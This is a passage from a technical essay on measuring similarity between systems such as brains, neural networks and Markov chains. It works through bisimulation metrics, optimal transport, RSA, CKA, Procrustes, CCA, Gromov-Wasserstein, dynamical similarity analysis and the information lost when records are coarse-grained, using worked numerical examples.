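We can also solve the equations iteratively, starting with u and v at zero and substituting each result into the right-hand sides. The first round gives u = 0.18 and v = 0, which is a one-step comparison. The second gives u = 0.196 and v = 0.032, because the difference at state 0 now affects state 1. Each further round includes one more future step.

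The metric compares every state of X with every state of Y, so the order of the states has no effect. However, X and Y must share a set of outputs. If swapping Y's labels also swaps its outputs, the distances rise to 0.86 and 0.83. The table below shows how the swap affects each measure so far.

| Measure | Original labels | Y's labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance between rows, state 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
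| Earth mover's distance between rows, state 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Williams's weighted sum, independent runs | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| Kullback-Leibler rate of X from Y, bits a step | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Bisimulation distance, state 0 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Bisimulation distance, state 1 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

A bisimulation metric can compare more than outputs and next states. *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* (2017) also compares how long each system stays in a state before moving on, and takes the largest of the separate differences instead of adding them. A transition matrix alone omits duration, so a brain and a simulation running a million times slower could have the same matrix. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the approach to continuous states, which would allow an observer to compare voltages without first choosing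 a threshold to make them discrete.

### What the discount does

The figure of 0.9 was arbitrary, and it has a large effect on the result:

| Discount | Distance between the 0 states | Distance between the 1 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 1 |

A result in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) explains the bottom row. The undiscounted distance is the lowest probability, over all matchings, that the two systems ever give different outputs. X and Y will eventually give different outputs however we match them. With a discount of 0.9, we can imagine that the comparison has a one-in-ten chance of ending before each step. The distance is then the lowest probability that the outputs differ before the comparison ends.

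Calo and colleagues use a different scale, on which a difference in output counts for only 1 minus the discount at each step. With a discount of 0.9, the distances between the like-labelled states of X and Y are about 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 under the other rule. Their version roughly measures the share of time that the outputs differ, with early steps weighted more heavily. As the discount approaches 1, this share approaches 4% for X and Y, which is the difference between the shares of time they spend in state 0. The share of time seems more natural for comparing experiences, because two people whose experiences differed for one second in a lifetime would be almost perfectly alike, even though the probability of their ever differing would be 1.

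Without a discount, the distance can also change abruptly. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares repeated tosses of a fair coin with repeated tosses of a coin that may be slightly biased. The distance is 0 if the second coin is exactly fair and 1 if it has any bias at all. Even a small bias matters because it changes the long-run behaviour. If each tail adds a point and each head subtracts one, the fair coin's score swings ever further in both directions, whereas the score of a coin biased towards tails eventually climbs without limit. Yet the bias can be hard to detect. If the coin lands on tails 51% of the time, the Kullback-Leibler rate is about 0.0003 bits a toss, so it takes about 3,500 tosses to double the odds that the coin is biased.

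These jumps matter because nobody knows the transition probabilities of a brain exactly. In another example from Fatmi and colleagues' 2026 paper, a state s is at distance 0.05 from each of two other states, t and u. A small change in the probabilities increases the distance from s to t proportionally, but the distance from s to u jumps to 1. The paper gives an efficient method for finding which distances can jump, and in the paper's experiments this added little to the computation needed for the distances themselves.

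A discount removes the jumps, but it can hide large differences in the long run. Suppose one coin always lands on heads, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing on tails at each toss, after which it always lands on tails. With a discount of 0.9, the distance between them is only about 0.009, even though the second coin is certain to get stuck on tails eventually. The discount also sets a timescale. If one step lasts a millisecond, a discount of 0.9 puts about two thirds of the weight on the first ten milliseconds, which is much less than it takes to hear a word.

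Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, object that the discount favours the short term and is a tuning parameter often included for mathematical convenience. Without a discount, however, the equations can have more than one solution. If we compare X with itself, they become u = 0.1u + 0.9v and v = 0.2u + 0.8v. Any equal values of u and v solve them, so X could be at distance 0 or 0.7 from itself. Fatmi and colleagues avoid this by taking the smallest solution.

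Zurek and colleagues define the distance as the value of a game. A challenger tries to expose a difference by choosing one of the two states and an action from it. A matcher replies with an action from the other state and a matching of the next states. The challenger's score is the total difference in reward. The game always has a single value, but it can be infinite. For example, if we treat the outputs of X and Y as rewards, they differ on at least 4% of steps forever, so the total grows without limit.

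### Comparing noisy systems

Running two systems side by side and counting how often they disagree is a poor way to measure their similarity when they are noisy. Two exact copies of X that run independently will be in different states about 30% of the time, because chance soon separates them even if they start in the same state. X and Y disagree about 32% of the time, so the count barely distinguishes Y from a copy of X. The count can even rank systems in the wrong order. A component stuck in state 1 would disagree with X only 18% of the time, so it would appear more similar to X than an exact copy does.

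The same problem affects some tests of models. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) proposes training models to predict an animal's behaviour and brain activity, and defines a model's capacity as the accuracy of its predictions, for example on recordings not used in training. If accuracy means agreement with one recording, a perfect copy of a noisy system could score lower than a model that always predicts the most common state. A fairer test would compare the range of recordings the model produces with the range the animal produces.

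But comparing the distribution of states at each moment is not enough either. A fair coin and a system that alternates strictly between 0 and 1, starting at random, each have an even chance of being in either state at any time. They differ only in how one moment relates to the next. To capture this, we need to compare distributions of trajectories, which are whole sequences of states. The Kullback-Leibler rate and bisimulation metrics both do this. Two copies of X have a bisimulation distance of zero because we can match their random moves, so that whenever one copy moves to state 0 the other does too. MICo, a variant that Zurek and colleagues review, takes less computation but treats the two systems' moves as independent, so it gives X a positive distance from itself.

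In *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) compare trajectories of neural activity. Sensory neurons respond differently to the same stimulus from one trial to the next, so the researchers compare the whole set of trajectories from one system with that from another. Their distance is roughly the least work needed to turn one set into the other. They also require the matching to be causal, so it cannot use one system's future to determine the other's present.

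An example in their paper shows why the condition matters. One neuron makes a small random movement at the first step and then a larger one in the same direction, so its first step determines its second. Another neuron stays at zero for the first step and jumps at random at the second. The final values of both have a spread of 1.5 units. If the first neuron's early movement has a spread of 0.5, the ordinary transport distance between the two is 0.5 and the causal distance is about 1.58. As the early movement becomes smaller, the ordinary distance falls to zero, but the causal distance falls only to 1.5. It stays large because the second step can be predicted from the first in only one of the neurons, even though their trajectories look almost the same.

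Calo and colleagues show that, with suitable costs, a bisimulation metric is exactly an optimal transport distance between whole trajectories under this kind of causal condition. The step-by-step equations for u and v above are therefore a way to compare infinitely long trajectories without listing them.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also built three artificial systems with quite different dynamics. One had a single stable resting point, one had two, and one had a line of them. They adjusted the inputs and the noise until all three had the same average activity and the same variability at every moment. Distances based on those two quantities could not separate the systems, but the causal distance could. Comparing two brains only by their average responses could likewise miss differences in their dynamics.

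Another test used two models that generate images by gradually transforming random noise. Each model was given ten prompts, such as "bird" and "machine", and its internal activity was recorded as it produced images. Individual trajectories of this activity ended in pictures that fitted the prompt, but averaged trajectories gave pictures that were largely indistinguishable from one prompt to another. The causal distance detected differences between prompts that a distance between averages missed, but so did a distance that combined the averages with the variability at each moment.

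The causal distance uses only averages and covariances (how strongly pairs of measurements vary together), so it can miss differences between systems whose noise does not follow a normal distribution. It still needs a great deal of data, because a recording of 100 neurons at 100 moments has about 50 million separate covariances to estimate. For the image models, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues first reduced more than 16,000 dimensions to ten, and checked that the distances stabilized as they varied this number between two and twenty.

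## Comparing systems that share no states or coordinates

The measures in the previous section need states or outputs that both systems share. A brain and an artificial neural network share none. Two human brains also share none at the level of single neurons, because nobody can say which neuron in one is the counterpart of a given neuron in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe how this complicates testing brain models, because someone has to define which units of the model correspond to which channels of the recording, such as single cells or voxels.

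One way to compare such systems is to present the same stimuli to both and compare the resulting patterns of activity. This compares internal representations, but it still involves the observer's representation φ(S), because someone has to decide which activity to record and how finely. The record is usually a table with one row for each stimulus and one column for each recorded unit. Two such tables can be matched row by row, even if there is no correspondence between their columns.

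### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept in a neural network gets its meaning from its position in activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit, and each pattern of activity is a point in it. Concepts are similar if their points are close together.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this theory explains similarity only within one space. To say that two people's concepts of a dog occupy the same position, we must first know their spaces have the same dimensions. That requires the dimensions to mean the same thing in both people, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. In Townsend's retelling of the argument (*Representation in Neural Networks*, 2023), two people can share a thought even though their brains almost certainly differ in their connections and patterns of activity.

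Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that meaning depends on relations between points, but argued that we can compare those relations across spaces. They calculated the distance between every pair of points in each space and correlated the two lists of distances. The method doesn't require knowing what any dimension means, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. They claimed only to compare neural representations, and allowed that we may be unable to compare experiences.

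To test the method, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they likened to species with different sense organs:

- The "real" encoding gave the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each intensity as eight binary digits, making 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian encoding turned each intensity into a bump of activity across five units.
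- The sequential encoding discarded the light readings and gave only the sample's place in the list, so sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The list was sorted by colour, so this number still carried some information.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units between the inputs and the outputs. The distances between hidden-unit patterns correlated above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding, above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat less between these and the sequential encoding. The agreement between the real and Gaussian networks is unsurprising, because their inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1. The sequential encoding is the better test because its inputs were almost uncorrelated with the others.

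In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only the real and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those that learned it, networks of different sizes but the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.93. The hidden units were not simply copying the inputs, since their correlation with the inputs was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. But the correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training. The experiments therefore show fairly convincingly that systems with different numbers of units can have similar geometry. They give much weaker evidence that systems with different senses can, which is the more important question for comparing a human with an octopus.

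*Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that these simulations leave another part of Fodor and Lepore's attack unanswered. The paper concerns people who have learned different things from their different histories. A dog breeder and someone bitten by a dog may place dogs at different distances from danger, although both have the concept of a dog. The correlation would fall, but it would not show whether their concepts differ or only their beliefs about dogs. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned from the same set of colours, so this difficulty did not arise.

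Colour may also be an unusually favourable case. When Townsend applied an extended version of the method to networks that recognise faces, the relations between the categories could vary between networks, while his colour networks were much more consistent.

### Comparing the relations within each system

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience, is essentially the same calculation. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) complains that cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning often rediscover one another's results on this subject. RSA has three steps:

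1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record how each unit responds.
2. For each system, calculate how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. This gives a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Correlate the entries of the two tables. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a system with two units responds to stimuli A, B and C with the activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances are 3 from A to B, 4 from A to C and 5 from B to C. Another system has three units and responds to the same stimuli with (0, 0, 8), (3, 6, 14) and (8, 4, 0). Its activations are different, but its distances are 9, 12 and 15, three times those of the first system, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that researchers can compare tables of distances directly between animals and models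 because the tables leave out the roles of individual neurons.

A correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee that the two shapes are the same. The distances 10, 11 and 12 form a nearly equilateral triangle, but they correlate perfectly with 3, 4 and 5. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which makes RSA sensitive only to their order, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes. The distances 3, 4 and 6.9 would then match 3, 4 and 5 perfectly.

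Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the same tables of activity. We first subtract each unit's average response, so that all responses are measured from the centre. For each pair of stimuli, we then multiply the two responses unit by unit and add up the products. The total is positive if the two stimuli move the system away from its average in broadly the same direction and negative if they move it in opposite directions. In the two-unit system, it is −0.22 for A and B and −5.56 for B and C. If K and L are the tables of these totals for the two systems, linear CKA is

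CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 for the two-unit and three-unit systems above. CKA is closely related to RSA. If we square the distances in a dissimilarity matrix, subtract the row and column averages and add back the overall average, we get −2 times the table K. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that RSA and linear CKA are equivalent with suitable centring.

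### Fitting one system's activity to the other's

Other methods fit a transformation from one table of activity to the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) classes Procrustes analysis and linear regression among them. These methods differ in which transformations they allow.

In Procrustes analysis, we centre both sets of responses and, if one system has fewer units, add columns of zeros to its table. We then rotate or reflect one set until corresponding points are as close together as possible. The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains. If we also scale both sets to the same overall size beforehand, the distance between the two-unit and three-unit systems is zero. The Procrustes distance is a metric, so it suits the stepwise arguments from humans to apes to monkeys discussed earlier. Subtracting CKA from 1 does not give a metric,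 but the angle whose cosine is CKA obeys the triangle inequality.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each system such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with those already found. The similarity score is usually an average of these correlations. One variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which activity varies least. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the original activity.

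Linear predictivity uses regression to predict each unit in one system from all the units in the other. The score is the average correlation between the predicted and actual responses, and it can depend on which system is used to predict the other. For example, a system with a hundred units may predict a two-unit system perfectly, while the two-unit system predicts the larger one badly.

Soft matching is the strictest of these methods. It pairs units that respond similarly across the stimuli, and it can split a unit's weight among several partners if the systems have different numbers of units. This is a transport problem, like calculating the earth mover's distance.

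A third system, the two-unit system with the first unit's responses multiplied by four, shows how much the choice matters. Its activations are (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 4), and the distances between them are 12, 4 and about 12.6. The table compares the original two-unit system with the other two systems.

| Measure | Three-unit system | Stretched system |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, correlation of distances | 1 | 0.07 |
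| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.72 |
| Procrustes distance, after equalising size | 0 | 0.51 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |

RSA gives the original and stretched systems a similarity score near zero, while CCA gives them a perfect score because a weighted sum can undo the stretching.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the debate over whether a measure should ignore invertible linear maps. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should, because the next layer of a network could undo any such map without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues replied that these maps can change how a network trains. They also pointed out that, when there are more units than stimuli, a measure that ignores these maps treats any two sets of responses as equivalent if both vary in as many ways as the stimuli allow.

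This second problem affects the example above because a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. CCA would therefore give a perfect score to any two systems whose responses to three stimuli form triangles. The problem can also affect real data. Wu and colleagues excluded both versions of CCA from their analysis of brain scans because the large number of voxels relative to stimuli inflated the scores.

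### Matching without labels

All these methods need to know which response in one system belongs with which response in the other. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance does not. Its inputs are a table of distances for each system and a weight for each stimulus, usually the same for all of them. It looks for the matching that minimises

Σ (d_X(i,k) − d_Y(j,l))² mᵢⱼ mₖₗ,

where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two systems and mᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that matches stimulus i to stimulus j. The minimum, or often its square root, is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. It is zero if some matching preserves every distance and weight. The two systems don't need to have the same number of stimuli, because a matching can divide a stimulus's weight.

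Suppose the distances between three stimuli are 3, 4 and 5 in both systems, but we don't know which stimulus is which in the second system. There are six one-to-one matchings. Their sums of squared differences between matched distances are 0, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8, so only the correct matching fits perfectly. If the distances are 3, 4 and 4, two matchings fit perfectly. If the distances are all 4, all six matchings fit perfectly, and we can't tell from the distances which stimulus is which.

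Churchland relied on a similar idea when he adopted Laakso and Cottrell's method in 1998. According to Townsend, he imagined connecting the typical points for each category with lines to form a many-dimensional solid, and claimed that two such solids would generally fit together in only one way. He also proposed a measure of similarity, 1 minus the average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′), where AB and A′B′ are corresponding distances. Because this formula counts the difference in size, it gives 0.5 for the two-unit and three-unit systems, while RSA gives 1.

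A matching made without labels can also be wrong. For the original and stretched systems, the best matching swaps B and C, because the shortest distance is between A and B in one system and between A and C in the other. Such an error is useful evidence that the geometries differ if we know the true labels, but otherwise we may have no way to notice it. The best matching is also hard to find for large sets of stimuli, and practical algorithms may return one that no small change improves, even though a very different one would fit better.

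### Which differences do not count

Klabunde and colleagues classify measures by their invariances, which are the changes to a system's responses that leave the score the same. Anyone who uses a measure is assuming that these differences between systems don't matter.

| Measure | Reordering units | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching, correlation score | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
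| RSA, Euclidean distance | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| RSA, correlation distance | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Procrustes distance | Ignored | Ignored | Counts, unless sizes are equalised | Counts |
| CCA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, Euclidean distance | Ignored | Ignored | Counts, unless distances are rescaled | Counts |

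RSA has two rows because the result depends on the dissimilarity measure. Wu and colleagues use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two responses across the units, and describe RSA as invariant to rotation. RSA is invariant to rotation with Euclidean distance, but not with correlation distance. Suppose two units respond to one stimulus with (1, 2) and to another with (2, 1). The first response rises from one unit to the next and the second falls, so their correlation is −1 and the distance is 2, the maximum. Rotating both responses by 45 degrees gives about (−0.7, 2.1) and (0.7, 2.1). Both now rise, so their correlation is 1 and the distance is zero.

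Rotation may matter when comparing the makeup of two systems. If one neuron responds only to stimulus A and another only to stimulus B, a rotation can produce a system in which both neurons respond to both stimuli. Integrated information theory, which ties experience to the causal roles of a system's parts, might treat those systems as quite different. Klabunde and colleagues describe a space of word meanings whose axes stand for scales such as bright to dark, so rotating the space would mix up the scales.

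Ignoring uniform scaling is also questionable. If one brain responded to everything half as strongly as another, CKA would be 1. That is reasonable if signal strength depends only on the recording equipment, but less so if a weaker response brings a fainter experience.

None of these measures depends on what a system is made of. If a computer simulation of a brain reproduced its activity exactly, each measure would show a perfect match. Williams wants the difference between neurons and transistors to count, so he would need another measure for it. These measures also capture only part of a system's structure, because two systems can respond to a set of stimuli in the same way through different connections. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism from RSA may explain some of the contradictory findings about how closely artificial networks resemble primate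 vision.

### How far the measures agree

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". The choice between them matters more because they don't always agree.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a linear CKA close to 1 implies high Procrustes similarity and high scores for ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalises large weights. But good linear prediction doesn't imply high CKA. In the earlier example, linear prediction recovers the stretched system perfectly from the original, yet their CKA is only 0.72. The paper also explains why RSA and CKA should usually rise and fall together but can still rank models differently.

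Wu and colleagues tested how well different measures recover known groupings of 35 vision models, all trained on the same images. The models had different architectures, such as convolutional networks and transformers, and learned either from human labels (supervised) or from the images alone (self-supervised). Models with the same architecture and kind of training formed a family. A measure does well on this test if it gives higher similarity within families than between them. They quantified the separation as d′, the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

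| Measure | d′ between model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Methods that fit one system to another separate systems less well as the transformations they allow become more flexible. Wu and colleagues also correlated the measures' similarity scores for pairs of models. Scores from RSA, CKA and soft matching correlated strongly with one another, while those from Procrustes and linear predictivity correlated moderately. Scores from the two versions of CCA correlated with each other but less with the rest.

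RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than more flexible methods on brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 natural images. The test was whether a measure gave higher similarity scores to the same visual region in two people than to different regions.

These results do not show that RSA is the best measure of whether systems are qualitatively alike. A measure can do well at telling model families apart by detecting any consistent difference between them, including differences that might have nothing to do with experience. A measure that separates the families poorly may be missing something important, or it may be detecting something they really share. Wu and colleagues leave this question open.

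They also combined the measures using similarity network fusion, which builds a network of models for each measure, with stronger links between more similar models. It then repeatedly adjusts each network towards the others, so links supported by several measures become stronger. This raised d′ to 12.42 for the models, and to 21.45 for the brain regions, nearly five times the best single measure. In the fused network, self-supervised models of different architectures formed one group, so the kind of training sometimes mattered more than the architecture. But the fused similarity between two models depends on which other models are in the set. Adding a squid to a comparison could change the similarity between a human and an octopus, which is a problem for a measure that is supposed to describe only those two systems.

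Agreement between measures also depends on which systems one compares. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes to 27 representations, including trained models and simpler controls such as spectral features that involve no learning. All three measures ranked the 27 similarly, and the gap between pre-trained models and the spectral features was of the same order of magnitude under each. Much of this agreement came from the distance between the trained models and the controls, and the measures disagreed substantially when the controls were removed. CKA changed the order of the trained models most, moving a codec and a model trained on music up and a supervised model down.

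Suppose, for example, that one measure gives three trained models scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, another gives them 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80, and both give a control 0.10. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.996, although the measures rank the trained models in opposite orders. Similarly, in Williams's cases, several measures might agree that a friend's brain is closer to one's own than a language model is, but disagree about whether an octopus is closer than a squid. Even the easy comparison requires stimuli that can be presented to both a brain and a language model, and it is far from clear what counts as the same stimulus for both.

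Each measure also leaves choices to the user. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* notes that RSA doesn't specify the distance or the statistic for comparing the tables, and that its version of Procrustes requires the user to choose how many dimensions to keep. Noise and the choice of stimuli can also shift the scores, as the next section explains.

### Comparing dynamics as well as geometry

The geometry of a set of responses does not show how a system moves between them. For example, if the hand of one clock moves forward one hour at each step and the hand of another moves forward five, both eventually visit all twelve hours. The distances between the positions are the same on both clocks, so RSA on the positions would give a score of 1, even though the hands visit them in different orders.

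Bisimulation metrics would detect the difference, but they require the systems to have a common set of outputs. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which dates from 2023, is a way to compare dynamics without one. It has three steps:

1. Record each system's activity over time.
2. Find a description of the activity in which one matrix approximately turns each moment into the next.
3. Rotate one system's description so that its matrix is as close as possible to the other's, and measure the remaining difference.

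The second step relies on Koopman theory, which represents nonlinear change as linear change in a different, often larger, set of quantities. For example, if a positive number is squared at each time step, it changes nonlinearly, but its logarithm doubles, which is a linear change. For real systems, nobody knows the right quantities in advance, so DSA approximates them from the recording.

The third step is a modified Procrustes analysis, as *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) describes it. If A_X and A_Y are the two matrices, the difference is

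min ‖A_X − C A_Y Cᵀ‖,

where C ranges over rotations and reflections and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two clock hands turn by 30 and 150 degrees at each step, and the difference between their matrices is 2.45. The most that two rotations in a plane can differ is 2.83. A hand that moves one hour backwards would be at distance zero from the hand that moves one hour forwards, because a reflection turns one motion into the other.

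*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version of the method for large comparisons. It reports that, in tests on simulated nonlinear systems and recurrent neural networks (whose activity feeds back into itself), this version compared dynamics reliably and had the speed of geometric methods.

*Beyond DSA* (2026) compares systems by conjugacy instead. Two systems are conjugate if an invertible map between their states carries every step of one into the corresponding step of the other. This captures the idea that the systems do the same thing in different coordinates. The observer chooses which maps to allow, and that choice can determine whether systems that decay at different rates count as having the same dynamics. Suppose one quantity halves at each step and another falls to an eighth of its value. Cubing carries each step of the first into a step of the second, so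 the systems are conjugate if the map only has to be continuous in both directions. They are not conjugate if the map must also be smooth in both directions, because the inverse of cubing, the cube root, has an infinite slope at zero.

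## The error added by an imperfect representation

Williams concedes that the divergence he proposes to measure is only approximate. He calls a system's full physical reality its *ontos*, written O(S), and holds that nobody can know it. An observer has only the record φ(S), and the available instruments limit what that record can contain. The difference between two records may therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between the two systems. For some measures, we can prove the direction of the error if the observer treats both systems alike.

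### Merging states hides differences

Suppose two systems each have four possible states, with probabilities P = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) for one and Q = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) for the other. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

0.4 × log₂ 4 + 0.1 × log₂ ¼ + 0.1 × log₂ ¼ + 0.4 × log₂ 4 = 1.2 bits.

An observer whose instrument merges the first two states into one and the last two into another gets (0.5, 0.5) for both systems, so the divergence falls to zero.

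This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If an observer applies the same coarse-graining φ to both distributions, then

D_KL(φ(P)||φ(Q)) ≤ D_KL(P||Q).

To see why, we can split the full divergence into what remains after merging and what merging hides:

D_KL(P||Q) = D_KL(φ(P)||φ(Q)) + Σ P(c) D_KL(P_c||Q_c).

Here c runs over the merged states, P(c) is the probability of c under P, and P_c and Q_c are the distributions within c. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so the last term cannot be negative. In the example, P_c and Q_c are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), or the reverse, for each merged state. Their divergence is 1.2 bits, so the entire difference between P and Q lies within the merged states.

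Another observer might merge the first state with the fourth and the second with the third. The merged distributions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and the divergence is still 1.2 bits. None of it is lost because the two states in each pair have the same ratio of probabilities under P and Q, 4 in one pair and ¼ in the other. But an observer who has only the merged record can't check those ratios, and so can't tell whether merging lost none of the divergence or all of it.

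The inequality also covers noisy instruments, as long as the noise affects both systems in the same way. A coarse record can therefore make two systems look more alike than they are. A large divergence in a shared record is good evidence that the systems differ physically at least that much, while a small one may only mean that the record is coarse. This makes Williams's claim that a friend's makeup resembles one's own harder to support than his claim that a language model's does not. His appeal to similarity at every level from atoms to organs helps, because a difference would have to go undetected at all of those levels.

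This protection has two gaps. The first is that the inequality applies to probability distributions, not to transition matrices. In the earlier three-state chain, where a and b lead to c with different probabilities, two observers who merge a and b in the same way can still estimate different transition probabilities out of the merged state if one mostly sees the system in a and the other mostly sees it in b. This doesn't violate the inequality, because their distributions over whole trajectories also differ. But comparing merged matrices can exaggerate a difference when the merged states fail the closure condition.

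The other gap is that the inequality can fail for the earth mover's distance, the measure that Williams names. If one component always sits at 0.49 volts and another at 0.51, the distance between them is 0.02 volts. A threshold of 0.5 classifies the first as off and the second as on, and if "off" stands for 0 volts and "on" for 1, the distance rises to 1 volt. The earth mover's distance is sure not to rise only if the coarse-graining never moves two states further apart, but a threshold can do this to states that lie close to it on opposite sides.

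### Williams's bound on lost fidelity

Williams also tries to say how much a single record loses. Let φₐ be a detailed record of a system and φ_b a coarser one that an observer could work out from it. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* gives the bound

D[φ_b(S)||O(S)] ≥ D[φ_b(S)||φₐ(S)].

The coarse record is at least as far from the system as from the detailed record. Williams derives this by applying the data processing inequality to the chain O → φₐ → φ_b, and adds that the proof depends on the choice of divergence.

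The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't fit the formula as written, because it compares two distributions over the same outcomes, whereas φ_b and O have different sets of states. If the divergence is the average error in volts, the bound can be false. For example, if a component is at 0.3 volts, a detailed record that rounds to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 0.5, and a coarse record that merges the lower two levels into 0 gives 0. The coarse record is then 0.3 volts from the truth but 0.5 volts from the detailed record.

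The bound does hold if D means information lost. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average number of further bits that someone who knows B needs in order to identify A. Since O determines φₐ, and φₐ determines φ_b,

H(O|φ_b) = H(φₐ|φ_b) + H(O|φₐ).

The last term can't be negative, so H(O|φ_b) ≥ H(φₐ|φ_b), which is Williams's inequality.

The same equation shows that the bound can be far below the actual loss. Suppose a system has eight equally likely states, and φₐ gives only the pair that the state belongs to, while φ_b gives only the half. Someone who knows φ_b needs one more bit to recover φₐ and two more to recover the state, so the bound is 1 bit but φ_b loses 2. If the system instead has 1,024 equally likely states, which φₐ sorts into four groups of 256 and φ_b into two groups of 512, then φ_b loses 9 bits, but the bound is still 1 bit. The shortfall is always H(O|φₐ), the information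 that φₐ loses, and an observer who has nothing better than φₐ can't estimate it from φₐ and φ_b.

Because this is a lower bound on the error, we can use it to show that a coarse record is poor, but not that any record is good. An observer with a single instrument has no finer record to compare with, so the bound gives them no information. Counting bits also treats all lost detail as equally important. Specifying the exact position of every molecule in a brain would take an enormous number of bits, but perhaps no experience depends on most of them.

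### What a metric adds

To show that two systems really are close, we need an upper bound, and for this we need a metric. If d is a metric that can compare the systems and their records on one scale, the triangle inequality gives

d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, φ(X)) + d(φ(X), φ(Y)) + d(φ(Y), Y).

The true difference is at most the measured difference plus the recording error for each system, and at least the measured difference minus both errors. For the components at 0.49 and 0.51 volts, the measured difference is 1 volt and each record is off by 0.49 volts, so the true difference must lie between 0.02 and 1.98 volts, and it equals the lower limit.

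Such bounds are useful when we know the errors. If a manufacturer guarantees that "off" components stay between 0 and 0.1 volts and "on" components between 0.9 and 1, each recording error is at most 0.1 volts, so two components with the same recorded state can differ by no more than 0.2 volts. Nobody can give a similar guarantee for a brain, because the error terms are distances from a record to everything it omits, including quantities no one has thought to measure.

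The Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so it would not give this bound even if we knew the errors. In the earlier example of a detour through a third system, the two steps added up to less than half the direct divergence. A recording error plus a measured divergence can likewise be less than the true divergence.

An observer who wants both guarantees could use total variation distance, which is a metric and obeys the data processing inequality. In the four-state example, it is 0.6 for the full record and 0 after the first merging. The observer still wouldn't know the recording errors.

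### Different instruments, noise and small samples

The data processing inequality requires the same φ for both systems. If the instruments differ, identical systems can look different. Suppose two components are each on 90% of the time. One instrument reads its component perfectly, while the other is wrong one time in ten and so records "on" 82% of the time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the accurate record to the faulty one is 0.036 bits, although the components are the same. If both instruments made errors at the same rate, the divergence would be zero.

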